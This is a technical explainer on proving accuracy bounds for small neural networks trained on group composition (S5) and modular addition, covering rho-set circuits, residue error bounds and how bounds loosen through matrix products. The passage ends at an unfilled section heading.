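A theorem in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* partly explains why training leads to such neurons. It covers any finite group, but the neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. In idealized training on the full table, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep. Its weights take the form "vector times matrix times vector", and the output vectors match the input vectors. Wu and colleagues had guessed this matching rule from modular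 addition, where the output phase is the sum of the input phases. The symmetry also requires the vectors to form a finite set and the neurons to cover all pairs, but the theorem does not show either.

### The change of variables

The matrices ρ(x) are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve dot products, so b · ρ(x)a equals ρ(x^-1)b · a. Define two new vectors:

c = ρ(x^-1)b and c' = ρ(y)b'.

The input to the ReLU becomes a · c - a · c', which no longer contains x or y. In the output weight, substitute b = ρ(x)c and b' = ρ(y^-1)c':

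b · ρ(z)b' = ρ(x)c · ρ(z)ρ(y^-1)c' = c · ρ(x^-1 z y^-1)c'.

Since ρ(x^-1) only permutes the rho-set, c runs through all its vectors once as b does, and the same holds for c' and b'. The new sum therefore contains the same pairs in a different order:

f(x, y, z) = -Σ_(c,c') ( c · ρ(x^-1 z y^-1)c' ) · ReLU( a · (c - c') ).

The three permutations now appear only in the combination q = x^-1 z y^-1, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. For example, multiplying x on the left by some g also multiplies the correct answer xy on the left by g, and every logit moves from z to gz. The element q equals the identity e exactly when z = xy. In modular addition, q is c - a - b, or -d, where c is again the candidate answer, so clock logits have this symmetry but pizza logits do not.

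Networks compute the sign with a simpler circuit of two neurons and an output bias. Since |s - s'| = 1 - ss' when s and s' are +1 or -1, the circuit's output, sign(z) · (1 - |sign(x) - sign(y)|), equals sign(x) · sign(y) · sign(z), which is the sign of q. A sum of circuits that each depend only on q also depends only on q.

### One forward pass for 14,400 pairs

As with clock logits, every pair (x, y) therefore has the same logits in a different order, and the same margin. The verifier runs the idealized network once, on the pair (e, e), where q is z, and subtracts the highest wrong logit from the logit of e. With 128 neurons, this takes about 128 × 120 = 15,360 multiply-adds, which is 14,400 times fewer than brute force. The rest of the proof, which covers the residue, takes longer than computing the margin.

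The same pass shows why the correct answer scores highest. On (e, e), the neuron for the pair (b_j, b_l) outputs ReLU(t_j - t_l). Its output weight is lower by exactly 1 for answers that send l to j than for all others. The lead of the correct answer e over an answer z is therefore

Σ_l ReLU( t_z(l) - t_l ), with l from 1 to 5,

where z(l) is the number to which z sends l. No term is ever negative, so no answer can beat e.

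Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer reaches the maximum for any projection vector, but their proof does not rule out a tie. If two of the five values t_l are equal, swapping them gives a wrong answer that ties with the correct one. If all five are different, there is no tie, because a permutation z rearranges the same values, so the differences t_z(l) - t_l add up to zero and at least one is positive for any z other than e. The margin is then the smallest gap between two of the values, because the correct answer leads by exactly that gap when the closest two are swapped, and no other permutation gives a smaller lead.

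With the values 4, 2, 0, -2 and -4, the 120 logits on (e, e) are:

| Logit | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | -2 | -4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 35 | 24 | 20 |

The margin is 2, and the closest competitors are the four swaps of neighboring values. For a projection vector of a given length, even spacing makes the smallest gap as large as possible.

The sign circuit can double this margin from 2 to 4. Every swap is an odd permutation, so a sign term with weight 1 adds 2 to the correct answer's lead over each swap, and the closest even permutations already trail by 4. The sign irrep gives the same value to 60 of the answers, so it cannot identify the correct one by itself, but Chughtai and colleagues found that removing its contribution to the logits raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴.

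These logits differ from the trace that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. In the evenly spaced example, the trace of the standard irrep explains only 53% of the variance of the circuit's logits, and the formula implies that no projection vector can raise this above 57%. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the trace explained about 79% of the variance left after subtracting the sign part, so that network probably does not use a single projection vector, although it answers correctly.

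Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer reaches the maximum for rho-sets whose permutation matrices split into just the irrep and the trivial part, as in the standard case. Their proof also covers a five-dimensional irrep of S5 with a rho-set of six vectors. For other irreps, the verifier doesn't need such a theorem because it can check directly from the forward pass whether the margin is positive.

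### What the symmetry requires

The change of variables needs three conditions in addition to the neuron formula:

- **Every pair is present.** The substitution moves each pair to another, so a missing pair would move too, and the sum would depend on x and y.
- **All neurons of the circuit share one projection vector.** Otherwise, the vector inside the ReLU would change with the reordering.
- **All pairs have equal coefficients.** If several neurons serve the same pair, the condition applies to their total.

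The verifier receives an explanation that lists an irrep, a rho-set, two vectors, a projection vector and a coefficient for each neuron. Before it relies on the single forward pass, the verifier checks that the proposed vectors form a rho-set and that the second and third conditions hold. It must also check that no pair is missing.

Removing one neuron from the evenly spaced circuit can eliminate its positive margin on 40% of the input pairs. Suppose only the neuron for (b_1, b_5) is missing. It would be on for ten of the 25 combinations in the coset example, or 5,760 of the 14,400 input pairs. For each of these pairs, some wrong answer differs from the right one by a single swap, and only the missing neuron would have lowered that answer's score. Without it, the two answers tie. A sign circuit breaks those ties but leaves ties with even permutations on 3,456 pairs. The pair (e, e) is among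 the 5,760 because its input to the missing neuron is t_1 - t_5 = 8, so the single forward pass would reveal the defect.

The pass on (e, e) would not reveal a missing neuron for (b_5, b_1), because that neuron is off on this input. The margin would still be 2, although 5,760 other pairs would have ties. The verifier therefore has to establish the conditions first.

Unequal coefficients are less of a problem. In the standard circuit, replacing every coefficient with the smallest one never increases any term in the correct answer's lead, so a verifier could use the smallest coefficient for all pairs and get a valid but looser margin. Wu and colleagues instead require equal coefficients. Trained networks do not always meet the conditions, but for about half of the S5 networks the resulting accuracy bounds were close to 100%.

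### How many neurons a circuit needs

The number of neurons a complete circuit needs grows with the square of the rho-set's size, which helps explain which irreps networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that their S5 networks learned the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign, since both have four dimensions. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest rho-set has five vectors for the standard irrep and ten for the product, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional irrep needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons, more than the 128 available, and none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned it.

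The explanation fits the two five-dimensional irreps less well. Their smallest rho-sets have six and ten vectors. (One table by Wu and colleagues gives 12 for the second, but their list of subgroups shows a set of ten.) Complete circuits would need 36 and 100 neurons, yet Chughtai and colleagues describe both irreps as learned about equally often.

### Why modular addition uses an integral

For addition modulo 59, the matrices of frequency k are the rotations through all multiples of 1/59 of a turn. They move any nonzero vector to 59 different positions, so the smallest rho-set consists of the corners of a regular 59-sided polygon. A full double sum would need 59² = 3,481 neuron pairs (b, b') for a single frequency, as many as there are input pairs. This count is inferred from the definitions; Wu and colleagues do not state it. The main network of Yip and colleagues has only 512 neurons for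 all four of its key frequencies.

That network uses a single sum instead. Each neuron has one phase, which applies to both inputs, whereas the vectors b and b' in a rho-set circuit vary independently. With independent vectors, shifting a and b by different amounts and the answer by the sum of those amounts leaves the logit unchanged. This sorts the 205,379 combinations of a, b and c into 59 classes, one for each value of d. With a shared phase, both inputs have to shift by the same amount, which leaves 3,481 classes, one for each combination of d and e = a - b. The shared phase produces the factor |cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| in the pizza logits.

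Only the absolute-value half of the ReLU contributes to the double sum, as in the integral. The linear half cancels because the vectors of the rho-set add up to zero. The 25 neuron pairs of the standard irrep give the exact value of the sum, so the trained network differs from the idealized one only by the residue. A modular addition network with about 116 neurons per frequency also has a quadrature error, and the published bounds on that error are loose.

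The integral approximation is less sensitive to missing neurons, however. Removing one of 116 evenly weighted neurons changes the sum for its frequency by at most 2π/116, or about 0.054, compared with a peak value of 2/3. In the permutation circuit, removing one of the 25 neurons creates ties on 40% of the input pairs. Wu and colleagues suspect that group networks with missing pairs also approximate the double sum by an integral. If so, a verifier would need an error bound for those networks as well.

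## Carrying the guarantee from the idealized network to the trained one

One forward pass gives the idealized S5 network's margin on all 14,400 input pairs. The trained network computes slightly different logits, so a verifier still has to show that the differences are too small to change an answer. Wu and colleagues do this with an inequality that holds for any network with one hidden layer. Evaluating the inequality takes nearly all the verifier's computation.

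### When an answer survives the residue

Let M be the idealized network's margin on an input pair. If every logit moves by less than M/2 when the trained weights replace the idealized ones, the answer cannot change. The correct answer's logit falls by less than M/2 and any rival's rises by less than M/2, so the correct answer stays ahead.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be. Write f(z) for the trained network's logit of answer z on the pair (x, y), and f₀(z) for the idealized network's logit. The trained network's lead of the correct answer xy over a wrong answer z is

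f(xy) - f(z) = [ f₀(xy) - f₀(z) ] - [ f₀(xy) - f(xy) ] - [ f(z) - f₀(z) ].

The first bracket is at least M, and the last is at most the largest change in any logit. The trained network is therefore right on the pair if

M > max_z |f(z) - f₀(z)| + f₀(xy) - f(xy).

Wu and colleagues use this condition. Its last two terms give the signed drop in the correct answer's logit. Suppose M is 10, one wrong answer's logit rises by 6, and the correct answer's falls by 3. The pair fails the half-margin rule because 6 is more than 5, half of M, but it meets the sharper condition because 6 + 3 = 9 is less than 10. If the correct answer's logit rises instead, the drop is negative, so the wrong answers' logits can rise further before the condition fails.

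A lemma in the paper's appendix omits the change in the correct answer's logit from the condition, which makes the lemma false. With a margin of 10, the correct answer's logit could fall by 6 while a rival's rises by 6. Each change is smaller than the margin, but the rival ends up 2 ahead. The paper's description of the verifier includes both changes, so the mistake seems to be confined to the lemma.

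### Bounding the change in a logit

To evaluate the condition, the verifier needs an upper limit on the largest change that doesn't require computing every logit. Write h for the list of the m neurons' outputs on the pair (x, y), u(z) for the list of m weights that connect the neurons to answer z, and bias(z) for that answer's bias. The subscript 0 again marks the idealized network. Then

f(z) - f₀(z) = (u(z) - u₀(z)) · h + u₀(z) · (h - h₀) + bias(z) - bias₀(z).

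The product u₀(z) · h appears once with each sign and cancels. By the triangle inequality, the size of the sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Writing |v| for the length of a vector v, every logit on the pair changes by at most

B(x, y) = max_z |u(z) - u₀(z)| · |h| + max_z |u₀(z)| · |h - h₀| + max_z |bias(z) - bias₀(z)|.

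The first term covers the residue in the output weights, the second the residue in the embeddings, and the third the residue in the bias.

The verifier can avoid running the neurons on each pair by using the fact that a ReLU never enlarges a difference. If two inputs are both positive, their difference passes through unchanged. If both are negative, it becomes 0, and if their signs differ, it shrinks. Let l(x) and r(y) be the lists of left and right weights, so that the neurons receive l(x) + r(y). Then

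|h - h₀| ≤ |l(x) - l₀(x)| + |r(y) - r₀(y)| and |h| ≤ |l(x)| + |r(y)|.

Taking the largest value of each length over all x and all y gives a single, looser bound for the whole network.

### The bounds on the evenly spaced circuit

The 25-neuron circuit with projection values 4, 2, 0, -2 and -4 shows how much residue these bounds tolerate. It has no bias and a margin of 2. Its neuron outputs are the same 25 numbers for every input pair, in a different order, so the vector of outputs always has length √200, or about 14.1. The left and right weight vectors for each input also have this length, and the output weight vector for each answer has length 2.

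Suppose each of these weight lists is off by 1% of its length. The output weights are then off by 0.02, and the left and right weights by 0.14 each. Even if the errors combine in the worst possible way, the first term of B is at most 0.29 and the second at most 0.57. Their sum, 0.85 after rounding, is less than half the margin, so every pair passes.

With an error of 2%, the sum can reach 1.72, so the half-margin rule fails, but a pair still passes if the correct answer's logit has fallen by less than 0.28. A 2% error in length is 0.04% of the squared length, so an explanation that accounts for 99.96% of each weight list's squared length is near the limit for this circuit.

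The looser bound fails sooner. At 1%, it allows each logit to change by up to 1.14. A verifier that avoids visiting each pair can't look up how far the correct answer's logit has moved, so it has to count this maximum change twice. The total of 2.27 exceeds the margin of 2, so the verifier gives a bound of 0%, even though the tighter calculation gives 100% for the same weights.

Bounds that take less computation can be looser by far more than a factor of two when errors pass through several matrices. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the max-of-K transformers, compares ways to bound how much the entries in a row of a matrix product can differ. The exact figure was about 1.8, while a bound that handled the matrices one after another, without multiplying them out, gave about 97.

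### What the error bound costs

For a group with |G| elements, brute force takes on the order of m|G|³ operations. The bound B lets the verifier handle the answers and the input pairs separately. It finds the longest output-weight list once for all pairs, and measures the neuron outputs once per pair for all answers. The verifier still visits every pair but no longer loops over the answers for each one, which reduces the number of operations to the order of m|G|².

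The verifier also loops over every pair to compute the correct answer's logit exactly in the trained network, and it estimates only the wrong answers' logits. The idealized network needs no such loop because, by symmetry, its correct answer has the same logit on every pair, and so does its highest-scoring wrong answer. In the evenly spaced circuit, these logits are 8 and 6, so the condition requires the trained network's correct logit to exceed 6 + B(x, y).

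The table lists estimated multiply-adds for S5, with 120 elements and 128 neurons. The estimates come from the formulas, not from measurements, and assume that all neurons follow the standard irrep, which has dimension 4 and a rho-set of five vectors.

| Step | Order of cost | Multiply-adds for S5 | Visits every pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the vectors form a rho-set | \|G\| × size² × dimension² | 48,000 | No |
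| Check projection vectors and coefficients | at most m\|G\| | about 500 | No |
| Build the idealized weights | m\|G\| × dimension² | 246,000 | No |
| Compute the idealized margin | m\|G\| | 15,360 | No |
| Find the largest output weights and their residue | m\|G\| | 31,000 | No |
| Compute the trained network's correct logits | m\|G\|² | 1,843,200 | Yes |
| Measure the neuron outputs and their residue | m\|G\|² | 3,686,400 | Yes |
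| Looser bound, in place of the previous two steps | m\|G\| | 61,000 | No |
| Brute force | m\|G\|³ | 221,184,000 | Yes, with every answer |

Wu and colleagues also bound the first and third steps by m|G|², but this is to cover irreps whose squared dimension is close to the size of the group, not because the steps visit every input pair. For the standard irrep, the two steps that visit every pair account for about 94% of the verifier's work. Compared with brute force, the symmetry argument reduces the computation for the margin by a factor of 14,400, but the computation for the whole proof falls by a factor of only about 38.

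The same applies to modular addition, since the inequality doesn't use the group structure. At p = 59 with 512 neurons, one pass over the input pairs takes 59² × 512, or about 1.8 million, multiply-adds. The 870 pizza cases take 3,480 terms and the 29 clock cases take 116, so with this kind of error bound, reducing 870 cases to 29 saves less than 0.2% of the computation. The number of cases noticeably affects the total computation only if the verifier can also bound the residue without going through every pair.

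In modular addition, the margin must also cover the quadrature error, which Yip and colleagues bounded without going on to bound the residue.

### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different starting weights, all on the same random sample of input pairs, which was 40% as large as the full table. They then ran three verifiers on each network: brute force, one based on the coset explanation, and one based on rho-sets.

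| | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Rho-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Rho-sets, the 55 networks where the explanation holds | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The rho-set verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Most bounds were close to 100% or equal to 0%, so hardly any network had a bound near the mean of 50.4%. Practically all of that mean comes from the 55 networks where the explanation holds, whose bounds average 91.7% (55% of 91.7% is 50.4%). The weights of the other 45 networks depart from the circuit.

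Even where the explanation holds, it doesn't guarantee a good bound. All 45 networks with bounds of 95% or more must be among the 55 explained ones. The bounds for the other ten averaged between 54% and 77%. The coset verifier found positive margins for its idealized networks, but the bound on the residue was larger than those margins.

Wu and colleagues also obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on the 24 permutations of four objects and on the 60 even permutations of five. The explanation held for 52% of the networks in the first case and 22% in the second.

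The reported times exclude constructing the explanation, which means fitting irreps to the neurons and grouping their vectors into clusters. The clustering was fragile, so the researchers ran the process several times per network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. The highest of several valid lower bounds is still valid, but a single run would probably give lower figures.

The calculation also ignores rounding errors in computer arithmetic, so the guarantee strictly applies only to a network that computes with exact real numbers. A fully formal proof would also have to bound these errors, which matter most for pairs that pass the test narrowly.

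### Why the saving is only threefold

The threefold saving in time is much smaller than the 38-fold saving in operations. Wu and colleagues report only total times, so the cause of the difference isn't clear. Fixed overheads probably matter at this size. Brute force also consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which processors handle very efficiently, while the verifier performs many small and varied checks.

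The saving has some value compared with partial brute force. Jason Gross, the lead author of the original work on compact proofs, explains in AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast interview, that running a network on half of its inputs can already prove an accuracy of 50%. In 0.75 seconds, brute force would cover about 34% of the S5 pairs and prove about that much accuracy. The rho-set verifier does better, with a mean of 50.4%, and much better on the explained networks, with a mean of 91.7%. On the unexplained networks, it does worse than brute force would in the same time.

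The verifier also identifies the pairs it could not certify, on average 49.6% of them, and one could run the network on only those. If brute-force time is proportional to the number of pairs, computing the exact accuracy this way would take about 1.84 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 for brute force alone. The saving shrinks to about 16%, and finding the explanation would almost certainly take longer than the time saved.

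Random sampling is a stronger alternative to proofs. If 460 randomly chosen pairs all come out right, we can be 99% confident that the accuracy exceeds 99%, with about 3% of the computation that brute force needs. But sampling can miss rare failures, while a proof covers every input and can give extra weight to those where mistakes are especially harmful. Gross also favors proofs because an automated system that explains networks can't meet a target for proof length and tightness with a plausible but false story. He considers it promising to combine the two methods, using sampling for the parts of a network that have no clear structure.

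### The argument from scaling

The main reply to the objection is that the saving grows with the size of the group. Brute-force running time grows with the cube of the number of elements, and the verifier's with the square. S6, the group of permutations of six objects, has 720 elements, six times as many as S5. With the same number of neurons, brute force would take 216 times as long, about eight minutes, and the verifier 36 times as long, about 27 seconds. The verifier would then be about 18 times as fast as brute force, up from 3 times for S5. This projection assumes that the measured times scale like the leading terms, and that the explanation fits networks trained on S6 as closely as it fits those trained on S5.

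The saving is much larger for tasks with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their results show what each reduction in cost does to the bound:

| Proof | Operations | Mean accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic in the number of possible inputs per position | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |

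The cubic proof requires about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. It also requires little understanding of the network: according to Gross, it is enough to know that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number, and everything else is treated as error. The number of operations grows exponentially with the length of the list for brute force, but only with the square of the length for the cubic proof.

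Gross told AXRP that brute force takes about a minute for four numbers, but that for 20 numbers it takes roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. The GPT-4 comparison greatly understates the problem, since his paper's figure of 2^148 operations is far beyond any training run.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to the group verifier. If a network of the same kind multiplied K elements instead of two, it would have |G|^K possible inputs, and computing an error bound by checking each one would still take time exponential in K. Removing the loop over answers saves only one factor of |G|, whatever K is. The looser bound avoids the exponential growth because it needs only the largest weights and residues at each position. For longer inputs, the verifier would therefore have to rely on the kind of estimate that already fails at a 1% error in the evenly spaced circuit. A useful proof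 would need networks with a smaller residue, or an error bound that takes more computation than the looser bound but less than checking every input.

### From accuracy to loss

Accuracy counts only whether the correct answer wins. The loss used in training also reflects how confidently it wins, and a guarantee about the loss is harder to obtain. Let D be the lead that remains after subtracting the residue bound from the idealized margin. Then the correct answer is at least D ahead of each of the 119 others, and the loss on that pair is at most

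ln(1 + 119 · e^(-D)).

Any positive D is enough to certify the answer. But with D = 1, the formula guarantees only a loss of at most 3.80, compared with 4.79 for a network that gives every answer the same logit. Proving a loss of 0.01 would take a D of about 9.4. Pairs that fail the accuracy test have a negative D and can push the average above the level of guessing.

Wu and colleagues tried a second method, which uses the symmetry to compute the idealized network's exact loss from one forward pass. The trained network's loss can differ from this by at most √2 times the distance between the two networks' lists of logits. Wu and colleagues found that neither method gave meaningful bounds, and suggest that better bounds would need new techniques.

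### Work since the S5 results

McCracken and colleagues give a theory of what networks learn, as does *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. These theories could help a program propose an explanation, but each trained network still needs its own error bound.

Gross has been applying the same two-part proof to crosscoders. The features found by the crosscoder serve as the idealized network. The verifier calculates the accuracy the model would have if the features described it perfectly, then bounds the difference from the real model. To bound this difference, the proof checks how strongly each pair of features interacts, since checking each input separately would save no computation. This takes roughly the computation of one forward pass multiplied by the square of the number of features.

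Treating each feature separately would take even less computation, but the verifier would then have to count every other active feature as a full-sized error. If 100 features were active on an input, each would have 99 such errors. Gross expects the bounds to be terrible. Checking groups of three or four features would tighten the bounds but take more computation, and he proposes doing so only in the parts of a model where the pairwise check shows strong interactions.

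## How residue outside the Fourier frequencies loosens the bound

A verifier certifies an input pair when the idealized margin exceeds the largest reduction that the residue could cause. In the main modular addition network of Yip and colleagues, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance of most neurons' inputs, so the residue looks small, but a worst-case bound on its effect can still be several times the margin, even if the network answers every pair correctly.

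### Following the residue through the network

Write the weights of neuron i, whose main frequency is k, as

e_i(a) = A_i cos(w_k a + φ_i) + ε_i(a)

u_i(c) = B_i cos(w_k c + 2φ_i) + η_i(c).

The cosines belong to the idealized network, and ε_i and η_i are the residue. On the pair (a, b), the residue adds ε_i(a) + ε_i(b) to the neuron's input. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the neuron's output changes by at most |ε_i(a) + ε_i(b)|.

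The output weights multiply these changes. Let Δ stand for the value at the correct answer minus the value at some wrong answer, u⁰_i for the idealized output weight and h_i for the trained neuron's output. The correct answer's lead over that wrong answer then changes by at most

Σ_i |Δu⁰_i| · |ε_i(a) + ε_i(b)| + Σ_i |Δη_i| · h_i.

This covers the neurons' input and output weights. The trained network also departs from the exact formula in other ways, and Yip and colleagues bounded only some of the errors:

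| Source of error | Size in the main network | Bounded by Yip and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Other frequencies in the neuron inputs | under 4% of variance for most neurons | No |
| Other frequencies in the output weights | under 2% of variance for most neurons | No |
| Output phase not exactly twice the input phase | error of 0.06 to 0.14 | Yes |
| Uneven spacing of the phases | error bound of 0.34 to 0.46 | Yes |
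| Skip connection | usually under 3% of logit variance, across 151 networks | No |
| Neuron biases | not reported | No |

The errors in the third and fourth rows are on a scale where the integral peaks at 4/3.

Part of the first row has a pattern that an explanation could include. The second-largest wave in most neurons has twice the main frequency and helps in the weak pizza cases. Among the third-largest waves, Yip and colleagues found a phase pattern only where neurons of frequency 12 carry a wave of frequency 36, three times their own. They found none among the fourth-largest.

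The phase mismatch in the third row is small. An error of 0.14 corresponds to an average mismatch of about 1.3 degrees, which leaves a residue of roughly 2% of the output wave's amplitude. Other frequencies in the output weights can leave a residue of up to 14%. The mismatch depends on the training data, though. In the networks measured in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, it generally grows with the share of wrong labels in the training data.

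The fourth row isn't a difference in weights. It is the quadrature error, which remains even if every neuron follows a perfect cosine.

The skip connection adds one term that depends on a and c and another that depends on b and c. A verifier can tabulate both exactly, but it still has to find the worst combination of the two.

A bias has its largest effect on the weak pizza cases. Let v be the pizza factor |cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|, and let g be the bias divided by the largest value that the sum of the neuron's two input waves can reach. If all neurons of a frequency have the same g, the integral becomes

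(2/3) · v · (1 - g²/v²)^(3/2) · cos(w_k d) for |g| < v, and 0 otherwise.

When |g| exceeds v, every neuron of that frequency is either always on or always off, so the ReLU no longer doubles the angle. With g = 0.1, the frequency keeps 98.5% of its strength at v = 1 and 87% at v = 0.34, but disappears at v = 0.1 and below. The formula leaves out the secondary waves, which would offset some of the loss.

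### Why 96% of the variance is not enough

Variance is a sum of squares, while the error bound depends on lengths, which are square roots of such sums. If the main frequency explains 96% of the variance, the residue has 4% of it, and its length is √0.04 = 0.2, or 20%, of the whole:

| Variance explained by the main frequency | Length of the residue, relative to the whole |
|---|---|
| 90% | 32% |
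| 96% | 20% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.75% | 5% |

The residue's length is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance, so halving the residue means cutting that variance to a quarter. Yip and colleagues report that across the 151 networks, the main frequency explains more than 90% of the input variance for most neurons. That leaves up to 10% unexplained for those neurons, so in some networks the residue could be nearly a third as long as the whole input.

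The second loss comes from assuming that every part of the residue counts against the correct answer. If 512 neurons each contribute an error of size s, the errors add up to 512s when they all have the harmful sign. When the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about √512 · s, or 22.6s, so the worst case is about 23 times the typical one. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is loose for the same reason, since the dot product of two unrelated vectors with 512 entries is typically only about 1/23 of the product of their lengths.

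The factor of 23 somewhat overstates the problem, because a proof has to cover the worst of many combinations, not a typical one. The largest of 205,379 independent random totals would be about 4.6 times the typical size, so the worst-case bound is about five times the largest effect that random residue would have. The cancellation also requires that no small group of neurons dominates the sum. He and colleagues found that their network, whose neurons have similar magnitudes, meets this condition.

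Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". In an ordinary ablation, researchers remove the part of a network that their explanation leaves out, for example by setting it to zero, and check whether the network still works. In a pessimal ablation, the verifier sets that part to whatever values would harm accuracy the most. The two can give very different results. In the 151 networks that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers, the explanation leaves out how attention depends on a number's position in the list. Setting that dependence to zero changed the mean accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, but a proof still has to show that it could not have caused errors.

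An example shows both losses together. Take a network with p = 59 and 128 neurons for each of the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, with evenly spaced phases and equal weights. On a pair with a = b, the correct answer leads its closest rival, at d = 19, by 2.11. Now suppose that the main frequency explains 96% of the variance of each neuron's input weights and 98% of that of its output weights, and that all residue entries within each of the two sets have the same size. To a first approximation, the lead changes by these amounts:

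| Residue in | Worst case | Typical size with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| Output weights | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Both | 5.8 | 0.17 |

If the signs are random, the lead is about 12 times the typical change, so the answer is almost certainly right. The verifier still counts the pair as an error because the worst-case bound is 2.7 times the lead. That bound is 34 times the typical change. The ratio is larger than 23 mainly because the bound adds the errors from the two rows in full, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

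For the proof to succeed on this pair, the main frequency would have to explain about 99.5% of the variance in the input weights and 99.7% in the output weights. The weakest pizza case, e = 4 with d = 20, has a lead of only 0.34, so certifying it this way would require about 99.97% and 99.99%, respectively.

### The margin budget at p = 59

A pair is safe if every logit changes by less than half the pair's margin, so with the clock margin of 2.11, each logit can change by just under 1.06.

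The pizza form tolerates smaller changes to the logits. At e = 27, the lead of 0.98 over the rival at d = 19 would allow each logit to change by 0.49, but the closer rival at d = 3 lowers that limit to 0.22. For the smallest pizza margin, 0.34, the limit is 0.17.

The table below gives the accuracy bounds for the equal-weight example, where δ is the largest change in any logit on any pair. The last column adds the secondary frequencies at β = 0.36, the strength that fits the published measurements.

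| Largest change in any logit, δ | Clock | Pizza | Pizza with secondary frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 86.4% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 72.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 49.2% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 22.0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As δ grows, the clock network fails on all pairs at once, while the pizza network fails on one class of pairs at a time. A class consists of the 118 pairs with a - b = e or -e, for a given nonzero e. The class e = 4 fails first. Classes 27, 12 and 7 have also failed by δ = 0.25, and classes 18, 22, 28 and 17 by δ = 0.3. The 59 pairs with a = b, where all the pizza factors are 1, fail last.

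Class 12 is among the first to fail. Two of the four frequencies are weak at e = 12, with factors of 0.19 for frequency 12 and 0.08 for frequency 22, although neither is as close to zero as the weakest frequency in classes 4, 7, 18 and 27. A verifier therefore has to calculate the margin for each class to find the weak ones, because looking for a single missing frequency would not be enough.

With secondary frequencies, all pairs are certified up to δ = 0.5, but none are at δ = 0.75. A pizza network without secondary frequencies would still have 22% of its pairs certified at δ = 0.75.

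### Errors that compound through matrix products

In the example above, the residue passes through only one sum over neurons. When several matrices follow one another, each can introduce an overestimate, and these multiply. Gross and colleagues studied this in their transformers for finding the largest of four numbers.

Attention scores determine which number in the list these transformers copy to the output. The scores come from a product of four matrices, and nearly all of that product follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. A matrix splits into components whose sizes are its singular values. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the largest singular value was about 7,440 and the second largest about 15, so the main pattern accounts for more than 99.98% of the sum of squared scores. Before scaling, the score rises by about 6.9 on average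 from one number to the next.

The researchers removed the leading components from each of the four matrices, which left a product of four residual matrices. To show that the network attends to the largest number, the verifier needs to know how much two entries in the same row of this product can differ. Different ways of bounding the difference gave very different results:

| Method | Bound on the difference |
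|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Twice the largest entry of the full product | about 2.0 |
| Multiply out part of the product, then bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 |
| Bound the matrices one after another | 97.06 |
| Lengths of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 |

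The methods for 5.67 and 97.06 both use the same rule. For a row vector a and a matrix B, the difference between any two entries of the product aB is at most

Σ_k |a_k| · (largest difference between two entries in row k of B).

This avoids calculating the product, but it loses information. Taking absolute values discards the signs that would have let terms cancel, and the largest difference in each row k may come from a different pair of entries, although the real difference uses the same pair in every row. Applying the rule to the four matrices in turn discards signs again at every step, and the result is 52 times the exact value.

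The scores of two neighboring numbers differ by about 6.9. A residue of 1.85, the exact figure, is too small to reverse their usual order, and so is one of 5.67. But a bound of 97 is about 14 times that difference, so the verifier can't rule out that the network attends more to 40 than to 50.

For this network, the accuracy bound fell from 63.5% to 29.3% when the verifier bounded the four matrices one after another instead of multiplying out part of the product. Across all 151 networks, the average bound fell from 60% to 28%. Bounding the matrices one after another saved hardly any computation at this size, as both proofs took about 2^21 operations. It would save a meaningful amount only in networks with larger matrices.

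The skip connection loosened the bound even more. In these transformers it bypasses the attention head, has small entries, and contributes almost nothing to accuracy. The mean accuracy bound was 63.3% with the row rule above, but it fell to 0.0003% when the verifier used only singular values for the skip connection.

Gross and colleagues suspect this obstacle is general. Errors in trained networks often don't build up from layer to layer, but a compact proof needs a short explanation of why, and there may not be one.

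The problem also affects modular addition if the verifier must run in time proportional to the number of parameters. In Yip and colleagues' transformers, the input weights e_i(a) are a product of the embedding, two attention matrices and the neurons' input matrix, and the output weights u_i(c) are a product of two matrices. Multiplying these out takes roughly 10 million multiply-adds, which is about a tenth of what brute force needs but more than 50 times the number of parameters. A faster verifier would have to track the residue through the separate matrices. Yip and colleagues hope to avoid this by describing which plane each matrix uses for each frequency, so that most of the product has a known structure.

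### Remedies and their costs

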